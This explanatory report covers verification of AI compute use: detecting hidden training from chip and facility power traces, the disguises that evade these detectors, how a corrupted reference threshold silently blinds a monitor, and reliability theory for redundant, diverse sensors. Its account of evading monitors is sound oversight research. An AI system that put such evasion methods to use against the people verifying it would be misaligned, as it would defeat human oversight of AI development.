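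A facility produces 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms daily. To monitor for longer, Kimpson and colleagues combine the recordings into one running test. They turn each recording into a factor:

factor = 1 / (2√p)

Here p is the share of training-free recordings that would score at least as high. An ordinary score with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, while p = 0.01 gives 5. The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. Without training, the factors average about 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent if the recordings are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the test raised three false alarms.

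The paper tests eight kinds of concealment. The strongest version hid 73 percent of individual five-minute recordings, but over a full day the running test still caught 87 percent of these runs. For nearly all of the rest, the evidence was not growing on average, so more days of monitoring would not have helped. This concealment did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In experiments with a small language model, the operator needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality, or 81 percent more after adjusting the training settings. The paper does not establish whether the largest models would need a similar increase.

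The meter responds to the rhythm of power use, whatever work produces it. In simulations of five loads that did not train a model, three classifiers of power traces each labeled at least 97 percent of every load's recordings as training. The loads included a power controller that cycled on and off, a repeating non-AI calculation and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. If two kinds of work produce the same power trace, they belong to the same identified set, and no improvement in the algorithm can separate them.

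The false-alarm rate also might not hold in practice. The simulated inference has no steady rhythm, but Wang and colleagues recorded regular cycles on real inference servers. Cycles from many independent servers might average out at a facility's meter, but a data center whose servers process large batches of requests in step could look like one that is training.

### Comparing work with what the operator declared

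The three detectors above need examples or a model of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs neither. The operator declares everything the chip will run. The verifier records what that work looks like and later flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson used a current probe to record 23.4 hours of current on one H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. A model trained only on recordings of this work scored each five-second window by how much it differed from them. Using a separate set of recordings, Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5 percent of declared windows exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

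The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows under each of five disguises, although it had not learned from any examples of training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference in 188 episodes that lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work that day.

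All 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise. Kimpson did not test the disguise that worked best in the earlier studies or let an operator adapt to the detector. The margin was also thin, since the alarm threshold was 0.629 and the disguised run most similar to inference scored as low as 0.658. Scores for declared work ranged from 0.39 to 0.68.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip ran something undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Those alarms are correct if operators must declare all work, but someone has to investigate each one to find out whether it involved training.

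Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method to these recordings, to test it on work they had not recorded. When given examples of disguised training, the classifier caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labeled all of the innocent prefill work as training. Without those examples, it labeled only 2.4 percent of prefill as training but missed one of the three runs completely. Kimpson used somewhat different equipment and did not fully reproduce the original accuracy, which may explain part of the problem. Still, a verifier would have had no sign of these errors from either classifier.

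### How a corrupted reference blinds the monitor

Kimpson's method depends on its *reference*, the recordings of declared work that define what is normal. One part trains the model to recognize declared work, and another sets the alarm threshold. The verifier must record both parts on the operator's chip while the operator controls what the chip runs.

Some errors in the reference are obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A monitor like this is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong, so Kimpson calls this a loud failure.

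In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no extra alarms on declared work. This can happen without any cheating. Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to train the model but included it in those used to set the threshold. Idling then looked unusual and scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working.

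Training in the reference has the same effect. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of the windows exceed, so if more than about 5 percent of them contain training, the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work, detection of the disguised run that looked most like inference fell to zero. Training in the recordings that the model learns from can also weaken detection, because the model then treats training as normal. When ordinary full training made up 7 percent of these recordings, the monitor no longer flagged a separate run of the same kind.

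A verifier can look for silent failures with a *positive control*, a piece of known training that the monitor should flag. The monitor with the missing idle recordings flagged only 0.17 percent of such training, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But the monitor with a threshold corrupted by 18 windows of training still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training while missing the disguised run entirely, so a control has to be as hard to detect as the hidden work it stands for.

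Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording of the reference and spread it over several days. A short reference from one day flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days. Witnessing is difficult because the verifier needs another way to know that the chip was not training during the recording. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first establish that the template warhead is genuine.

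### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Sensor | Who controls it | Readings per second | Data | Result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip | Operator, or cloud company | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 42.6% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | Verifier | About 10 million | 930 undisguised and 680 disguised recordings, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
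| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for a facility | Verifier | 20 (at least 2 needed) | Simulated power traces | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of day-long runs detected |
| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | Verifier | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours of current, one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes detected, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of windows detected |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies counted different things and used different disguises. Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest data but rely on telemetry that an operator might forge. A verifier could own the other sensors, but the evidence for them comes from a single H200 or from simulations. None of the studies used an instrument outside the operator's control to measure a real training run across a large cluster.

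### False alarms across 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip. If the same rate applied to each of 10,000 chips, the verifier would receive about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or about 27,000 a day. A team that could investigate ten alarms a day would need each chip to raise a false alarm only once in 24,000 hours, about 2,700 times less often.

The true rate could be much higher or lower, because this estimate comes from a single alarm, which occurred during 8.35 hours of idling. The monitor raised no alarms during inference, but the test day included only 0.475 hours of it. When a monitor raises no alarms in T hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T alarms an hour, at 95 percent confidence. For 0.475 hours, this limit is 6.3 an hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips. To show that the rate was below one in 24,000 hours, the verifier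 would need about 72,000 chip-hours of inference without an alarm. A cluster of 10,000 chips would provide that in 7.2 hours, if the verifier could be sure that none of them was training.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a similar problem. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent, it would wrongly flag about 310 of 10,000 chips doing other work in any 30-second period.

A verifier looking for very large training runs could ignore alarms unless many chips raise them at the same time. This would remove most false alarms if they occurred independently on each chip, but they may not. On one chip in Kimpson's recordings, the monitor flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows one day and 9 percent the next. If whatever changed between those days affected a whole data center, thousands of chips could raise false alarms together.

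## Redundancy: what a second sensor is worth

A verifier who cannot rely on one monitor can add another, such as a power meter alongside the chip's own telemetry. If the two err independently, the benefit is large and easy to calculate. Researchers tested this assumption on software and found that it did not hold. Their results help to estimate how much a second sensor is worth.

### Independence

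Two sensors are *independent* if, for someone who already knows the true state, an error by one gives no information about whether the other is also wrong. For a real violation, this means

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses

The same rule applies to false alarms in innocent cases.

The definition has to mention the true state because two good monitors respond to the same violations, so a flag from one makes a flag from the other more likely. That agreement is harmless, but the monitors also tend to make the same mistakes, which is dangerous. A verifier can measure this tendency only on cases where it knows the right answer, such as violations it has staged itself.

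### Voting rules

Suppose two sensors each have a miss rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and their errors are independent. Under an "either of two" rule, the verifier raises an alarm if at least one sensor flags a violation. A violation then escapes only if both sensors miss it, so the miss rate falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of violations. But an innocent case stays clear only if neither sensor flags it, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent.

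A "both of two" rule has the opposite effect, because a miss by either sensor lets a violation through. With three sensors and a majority vote, a violation escapes if exactly two sensors miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 percent) or if all three do (0.1 percent). The last two columns show the results of applying each rule to 10,000 cases, of which 100 are violations.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Violations missed | False alarms |
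|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 1% | 10 | 99 |
| Either of two | 1% | 1.99% | 1 | 197 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% | 19 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3 | 3 |

The best rule depends on which error does more harm. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either a software system or a simpler hard-wired system can shut down the reactor. This "either of two" rule suits a plant where a missed emergency is much worse than a needless shutdown. But a verifier watching 10,000 chips may be unable to handle twice as many false alarms. Of the rules in the table, only "two of three" improves both error rates, and it requires a third sensor.

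### The common-cause fraction

These figures are too optimistic if some failures affect both sensors at once. The simplest correction uses the *common-cause fraction*, the share of a sensor's failures that also take out its partners. Reliability engineers call it the beta factor. If each sensor has a miss rate p and the common-cause fraction is β, then

chance that both miss ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

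The first term covers failures with a shared cause. The second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

If each sensor misses 1 percent of the time and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects every sensor, two sensors miss together 0.108 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent if they were independent. Nearly all of this, 0.1 percent, comes from the shared causes. A third sensor cannot reduce that part, so it lowers the total only to 0.1001 percent.

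Shared failures matter more as the sensors get better:

| Miss rate of each sensor | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with a fraction of 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.81% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.108% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 |

The same formula applies to false alarms. Under the "both of two" rule, two sensors that each have a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise a joint false alarm in 0.11 percent of innocent cases, instead of the 0.01 percent expected if their errors were independent.

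A fraction of 0.1 is realistic for hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites an earlier study that found some data supporting values between 0.07 and 0.4. In that study's example, a "two of three" system must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 if the components failed independently, but only about 5 times once shared failures are included.

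Littlewood also doubts that the common-cause fraction stays constant when engineers improve the components, because shared faults may be of a different kind from individual ones. Suppose that each sensor's 1 percent miss rate consists of 0.9 percent from its own faults and 0.1 percent from shared ones. If better engineering cuts misses from individual faults to 0.3 percent but doesn't reduce those from shared faults, each sensor's miss rate falls to 0.4 percent. The rate at which both miss barely changes, from 0.108 to 0.101 percent, and the common-cause fraction rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Littlewood found little hard evidence on how often this happens.

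### Why separately built systems fail together

The common-cause fraction describes shared failures without explaining them. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), showed that because some inputs are harder to handle than others, programs can fail together even if the teams that wrote them had no contact.

They define the difficulty of an input as the share of all programs that might have been written for the task that would fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of these squares, which is always

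joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. Assuming independence gives only the first term, so the assumption is correct only if every input is equally difficult.

The same reasoning applies to sensors. Suppose that 80 percent of violations are easy to detect and a typical sensor misses 2.5 percent of them, while the other 20 percent are hard and it misses 40 percent. Its overall miss rate is 10 percent, as in the voting example. Two separately built sensors would both miss

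0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 3.25 percent

of violations. The squared average contributes 1 percentage point and the variance contributes 2.25. Once one sensor has missed a violation, the chance that the other also misses it is 32.5 percent instead of 10, because the first miss suggests that the case is a hard one.

A low failure rate does not prevent programs from failing together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which every program handles the same 99 percent of inputs correctly, so all failures fall in the remaining 1 percent. A single program fails 0.58 percent of the time. Two fail together 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

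Littlewood describes a similar model for hardware that Hughes published in 1987. In this model, the operating environment takes the place of the input. If an emergency pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so its backup is more likely to fail as well. In the worst case, some environments make every pump fail and the others make none fail, so a second pump adds no reliability.

Adding more programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that, for one spread of difficulty they considered realistic and an average failure rate of 1 in 5,000, a majority vote would need 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Voting increases the chance of failure on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. For example, if 60 percent of sensors miss a certain kind of violation,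 a two-of-three vote misses it 65 percent of the time.

In the example with hard and easy violations, an operator trying to avoid detection would commit only hard ones, and 16 percent of those would get past both sensors. An average over all kinds of violation can therefore make a pair of sensors look much safer than it would be against an adversary.

### Deliberately different sensors

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the teams work separately but draw on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when the teams have to use different methods, so that an input may be hard for one and easy for the other. If the two methods have failure rates of A and B,

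joint failure rate = A × B + covariance of their difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independent sensors would.

Suppose again that each sensor misses 40 percent of the violations that are hard for it to detect and 2.5 percent of the rest, but that a different 20 percent of violations is hard for each. Only 0.44 percent of all violations would escape both sensors, less than half of the 1 percent expected if their misses were independent. An operator who knew both sensors' weaknesses would gain much less from this knowledge, because a violation that is hard for one sensor is easy for the other. The chance of such a violation escaping both would be 0.4 × 0.025, or 1 percent, instead of the 16 percent when the same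 violations are hard for both.

It is hard to show that a real pair of sensors has this property. Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring the difficulty of even one input would take many independently written programs. Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to divide different methods among the versions for some systems in which one working version is enough. For "two of three" systems, they found no simple rule that didn't depend on conditions nobody can verify in practice.

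Sensors that start out different can also become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing and debugging can make individual programs more reliable but less diverse. A verifier who trains two classifiers on the same set of disguises takes a similar risk.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a possible threat. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million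 random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But in 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed on the same input, and in two of those tests eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed in only about 126 tests. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

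In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. But the California program failed on all 323 inputs on which the Virginia program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to mistakes that are easy to understand. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, several students calculated the angle the points formed. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.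 Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had corrected during an earlier experiment.

Redundancy still helped. According to the authors' later figures, the average failure rate fell from 0.07 percent for one program to 0.004 percent for a group of three, about a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.0001 percent. Littlewood and colleagues note that some "two of three" groups did considerably worse than some single programs. The average benefit is therefore a poor guide to the benefit in any particular system.

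### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, disputed the result together with some of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working on a small class project with no required development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. This process, described in Avizienis (1990) in *Software Fault Tolerance*, includes rules that isolate the teams and control their communication to keep their work as independent as possible.

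Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They found no evidence that the critics had tested independence themselves. They also argued that a later UCLA study had limited diversity by giving its teams a 64-page specification with detailed instructions on algorithms. A NASA study of 20 programs used a development method closely related to the one in that UCLA study, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The average failure rate in the NASA study fell from 0.6 percent for single programs to 0.02 percent for groups of three. The reply gives only one side of the argument, but the NASA result is hard to reconcile with the claim that careless methods caused Knight and Leveson's original finding.

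Keeping teams apart can also restrict the communication that helps software and system engineers find mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against writing separate versions of the software for its 777 airliner for this reason. The expense of writing each program several times was another obstacle, but language models have made this much cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again.

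### The effective number of sensors

When sensors produce numbers, such as watts, a verifier can average them to reduce random error. If the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical), n sensors are as accurate as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If each reading has an error variance of s², the average of n independent readings has an error variance of s²/n. If the errors of any two readings have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n, so the effective number of independent readings is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

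Ten power meters with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. Adding more meters can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise the value of the original ten to 5.3, which is a bigger improvement than any number of extra meters could provide.

The formula can greatly overstate the protection that extra sensors give when misses are rare. In the common-cause example with a 1 percent miss rate, the correlation between two sensors' misses is about 0.1, so three sensors have an effective number of 2.5. If they were as good as 2.5 independent sensors, all three would miss only about 0.001 percent of violations, but they miss 0.1 percent, a hundred times as many. A modest correlation can come from a rare event that disables every sensor at once, and that event accounts for nearly all of the violations that go undetected.

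### How many tests a claim needs

Sensors may share failures, so the most direct way to find out how often they miss together is to test them together. Suppose a verifier stages n violations and every one triggers at least one sensor. If the true joint miss rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 3/n. The verifier can then say with 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n.

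If two sensors each miss about 1 percent of violations and their misses are independent, both will miss the same violation about 0.01 percent of the time. To support that figure, the verifier would need to stage 30,000 violations without a joint miss. Showing that a single sensor's miss rate is below 1 percent would take only 300 staged violations without a miss, but multiplying the two sensors' rates assumes independence, which the larger test is meant to check.

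Higher confidence requires more tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a safety system must handle about 4,600 demands without failing before we can be 99 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They also recommend treating a program as new after each repair, because the repair may have introduced another fault. By the same reasoning, a verifier who retrains a classifier to catch a new disguise should restart the count of successful tests.

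Testing cannot confirm the lowest failure rates. Aviation regulators want critical failures to occur less than once in a billion hours, and showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates either.

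The 3/n bound also applies only to the kinds of case in the test, in the proportions the verifier used. Kimpson's monitor missed none of the 188 hidden episodes, so if the episodes were independent, its miss rate should be below 1.6 percent, but only for the one kind of disguise in those episodes.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified without assuming that the systems fail independently. They considered a complex system with a backup so simple that it might contain no design faults at all, as engineers might claim for Sizewell B's hard-wired system. Instead of asking how often the backup fails, they asked how likely it is to have any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

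joint failure rate ≤ failure rate of the complex system × chance that the backup is imperfect

If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This product is an upper bound because it assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the complex system does. Multiplying is valid if both probabilities are known, because the complex system's failure on a particular demand is not evidence of whether the backup has a design fault.

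In practice an assessor has to estimate them, and the errors in the two estimates may be related. The argument also leaves out physical breakdowns, which can happen even to a perfectly designed sensor. It would suit a simple, single-task device better than the classifiers that detect AI training, because nobody could plausibly claim that a classifier trained on examples will never miss a violation.

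## Common-mode failure: shared causes and how to find them

To reduce the common-cause fraction, a verifier has to identify what the sensors share, which can be hard to see while they are all working. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 began with the failure of airspeed sensors that engineers had kept separate.

### Air France 447

An airliner measures its speed through the air with *Pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that capture the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers compare this with the pressure of the surrounding air. According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, the Airbus A330 had three probes, each with its own computer and heating controller. The flight control computers normally used the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differed too much from the other two, the flight control computers rejected it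 and averaged the remaining pair. If those two speeds then disagreed, the computers rejected both.

This arrangement works well when one probe breaks. But on June 1, 2009, the plane crossed an area of storm clouds at about 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and ice crystals probably blocked the probes at the same time. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, but some enter the tube, and the heaters can melt only a limited number. The investigators found no fault in the heating controllers. Conditions were probably more severe than engineers had qualified the probes for, so testing each probe on the ground would not have revealed the problem.

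The measured speeds became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The crew made inappropriate control inputs and did not recognize that the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings failed, and all 228 people on board died. Blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two. BEA lists the crew's response among the causes.

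A blocked probe also corrupts readings that seem to come from other instruments. In one of BEA's examples, a blockage makes the indicated airspeed fall from 272 to 97 knots. The indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet, and a 30-knot headwind appears as a 249-knot tailwind, because the computers use the same pressure reading to calculate them all. The stall warning relied on separate sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. But the computers ignored those sensors whenever all three airspeed readings were below 60 knots, so failed probes could silence the warning too.

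The aircraft's motion sensors did not depend on the probes, so in the same example they would have continued to show a ground speed of about 431 knots. Ground speed cannot replace airspeed, but a steady reading would have been evidence that the aircraft had not suddenly lost 175 knots.

The weakness was already known. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that Airbus and Air France had begun to modify the probes but had not yet modified those on this aircraft. The European regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory.

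### Types of shared cause

Preckshot's 1994 report for the NRC, *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, lists severe environments and errors in design, calibration or maintenance among the causes of common-mode failure. Sensors can also fail together because they share a power supply, or because the people who use them make the same mistaken assumption.

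Ice was an environmental cause, and heat could be one in a data center. If a server room's cooling fails, several current probes may simultaneously become too hot to measure accurately.

A power supply shared by several sensors is easy to overlook when the monitored machines have a different one. Suppose a verifier's power meter and network tap both plug into one circuit, while the servers have battery backup. If the circuit fails, the servers keep running and neither instrument records what they do.

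Copies of one design have the same weaknesses. If a verifier uses copies of one classifier to monitor 10,000 chips, a disguise that gets past one copy will probably get past the rest.

Calibration and reference data determine how a monitor interprets its readings. If a verifier sets several alarm thresholds from one set of recordings, an error in the recordings shifts every threshold. An error of this kind made Kimpson's monitor miss all 188 episodes of hidden training.

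Maintenance can introduce the same mistake into every redundant sensor. A technician who enters the wrong scaling factor in one power meter may enter it in all of them. Preckshot suggests having different people calibrate redundant instruments.

Sensors that have no parts in common can still fail together if the staff who set them up share a wrong assumption. If everyone on the verifier's team believes that a large training run has to take place in one building, they may set every monitor to look for a whole run's activity at a single site and miss a run divided among several. The belief that a full pressurizer meant a covered core similarly misled operators at Three Mile Island.

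Some of these causes can be noticed before they do much harm. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, point out that common-mode failures in hardware are often spread out over time. Corrosion might disable one sensor this month and another the next, which gives staff a chance to replace the others. But a software fault can disable every copy as soon as they all receive the input that triggers it. Preckshot argues that this is why common-mode failure became more important as reactor protection systems used more software. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) still concentrates on hidden design defects in digital systems.

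### How to search for shared dependencies

By the late 1970s, work on reactor instruments had shown that redundancy adequately handles random failures of individual parts, but common-mode failures remained a problem. Engineers already kept redundant systems physically and electrically separate, but Preckshot calls this separation "the beginning, not the end, of common-mode failure concerns". Separate systems may still use the same signals, contain the same design error or depend on the same people.

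In simplified form, the search has four steps:

1. List everything that each sensor needs to give a correct result. Preckshot divides a system into *blocks*, the smallest parts whose internal failures will not spread to other parts. Two programs on one computer usually belong to the same block, because a fault in one can interfere with the other.
2. Mark each block that two or more sensors share. Separate copies of one design count as shared, since one cause could disable them all.
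3. Ask what event could disable or corrupt the shared block, and work out what every sensor would then show. The analyst assumes the most harmful output that is credible. For a monitor, that is usually a normal reading, because a blank screen would at least attract attention.
4. If nothing else would detect the problem, separate the sensors or make them different. Otherwise, record a reason for accepting the weakness.

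For the third step, Preckshot has the analyst assume that the shared block has failed, whatever the reason, and trace the consequences. The analyst does not need a complete list of events, and Preckshot considers it impossible to list every software error. Wood, Belles and colleagues (2010), in *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, later developed strategies for correcting the weaknesses found in such an assessment.

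The list in the first step is longer if the monitor is an AI system. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose checking whether the monitor shares an underlying model, training data, software tools, safety filters or hosting with the system it monitors. They do not count a component as independent if its origin is unknown.

Sensors can also share a gap in the records they use. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that observed 3,413 public addresses and calculated a digital fingerprint of each response so that anyone could detect later changes. At 74 addresses, the service stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so a genuine fingerprint could cover only the first part of a response. Two monitors that relied on the same shortened record would both miss anything after the cutoff, even if nobody had altered the record.

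### Telemetry and a power meter with one reference

Suppose that a verifier monitors a chip's power through its telemetry and through a meter on its power cable. Before monitoring begins, the operator runs a declared inference job. The verifier records the job with both sensors and uses it as the reference for normal power use. The first two steps of the search might produce this table:

| The result depends on | Telemetry | Power meter | Shared? |
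|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Sensor built into the chip's hardware | Verifier's meter | No |
| Data path | Operator's server | Verifier's recorder | No |
| Electricity | Server's power supply | Meter's own battery | No |
| Reference | Operator's run | The same run | Yes |
| Alarm threshold | Verifier's technician | The same technician | Yes |
| Quantity measured | Power | Power | Yes |

For the third step, suppose the reference run was faulty. The declared job uses 400 watts, but a forgotten background process was using another 80 during the run. Both sensors correctly recorded 480 watts, and the technician set both alarms 5 percent higher, at 504 watts.

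After the background process ends, the operator runs the declared job together with a hidden one that uses 90 watts. Both sensors correctly read 490 watts, and neither raises an alarm. With a correct reference of 400 watts, the threshold would have been 420 watts and both sensors would have detected the hidden job. The verifier cannot find the mistake by comparing the sensors, because their readings match throughout.

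To separate the references, the verifier could run the declared job on its own chip of the same model and use that recording for the power meter, which would set the meter's threshold at 420 watts. The verifier would also see that the two references differed by 80 watts, or 20 percent of the correct value. Kimpson and colleagues found differences of only 2 to 3 percent between chips of the same model, so the verifier would have good reason to investigate before monitoring began.

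The verifier should then repeat the search, because the repair may have introduced a new shared dependency. The verifier's own reference run uses the operator's program, so if the background process is part of that program, both references will be 480 watts and the original problem will return. The verifier therefore has to inspect the program too.

A search for shared causes should also check how the sensors' software treats their readings. If the meter's software discards data whenever the telemetry reports that the chip is off, one false telemetry reading can cause both sensors to miss a running chip. The A330's stall warning depended on the airspeed probes in much the same way.

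### Kinds of diversity

Preckshot divides diversity into six kinds and ranks the ways of achieving each. The table gives the most effective form of each kind and a possible use in AI monitoring.

| Kind | Most effective form | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | A fuse and a program that both limit power |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different designs from different manufacturers | Two types of current probe from unrelated manufacturers |
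| Functional | Different physical mechanisms | A filter that blocks network traffic and a switch that disconnects the cable |
| Human | Different companies | Classifiers from two companies |
| Signal | Different quantities that the sensors detect through different physical effects | Power use and network traffic |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and program structure | A random forest and a test for a repeating power cycle |

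Two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank above the same design from two manufacturers. Suppliers sometimes buy identical circuit boards and sell them under their own names, so two power meters with different labels may contain the same board. In software, using a different programming language ranks last, because modern languages share many features.

Two sensors may also measure different quantities through the same physical effect. Reactor instruments can measure both water level and flow from pressure differences, so a problem that affects pressure sensors could distort both readings. Preckshot ranks this pair below the pair of pressure and neutron flux, which depend on different effects. A power meter and a current probe on the same cable have a similar weakness, because both sense the current.

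Having different people design the sensors can make some of the sensors worse. Preckshot warns that a company with little experience of reactor protection may provide diversity but also make fundamental errors that a more experienced company would have avoided. The earlier rule for averages doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every extra sensor is equally good.

No single kind of diversity is always sufficient. Preckshot would accept two digital systems that used different computers from different manufacturers if they also had different software, or differed in both their functions and their signals. The rankings have no numbers, so an engineer cannot use them to calculate a common-cause fraction and has to document an argument for each pair.

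Monitors also need to be separate, even when they are diverse. If two very different monitors send their alarms through the same server, a fault in that server can silence both. Preckshot's method assumes that diverse parts fail together if they are not independent.

### The IAEA's rule for two devices

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors use *containment*, such as a sealed container, and *surveillance*, such as a camera, to detect whether anyone has moved material between inspections. When they use two such devices together, called dual containment and surveillance, the devices must not share a tampering or failure mode, according to a rule associated with the IAEA (2022) *Safeguards Glossary*.

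A metal seal and a camera could meet this requirement, because a power cut that stops the camera leaves the seal intact. Two cameras on one circuit would fail it. The telemetry and power meter in the earlier example would also fail it because a false reference run defeats both, even though one belongs to the operator and the other to the verifier.

The rule is stricter than a limit on the common-cause fraction because an operator who knew of a shared weakness could exploit it every time. A verifier could accept a small fraction if shared failures were random and rare.

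### Sagan's objection to redundancy

Adding protection can also make a system less safe. Sagan (2004) made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when experts were urging the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan called the argument's three parts common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

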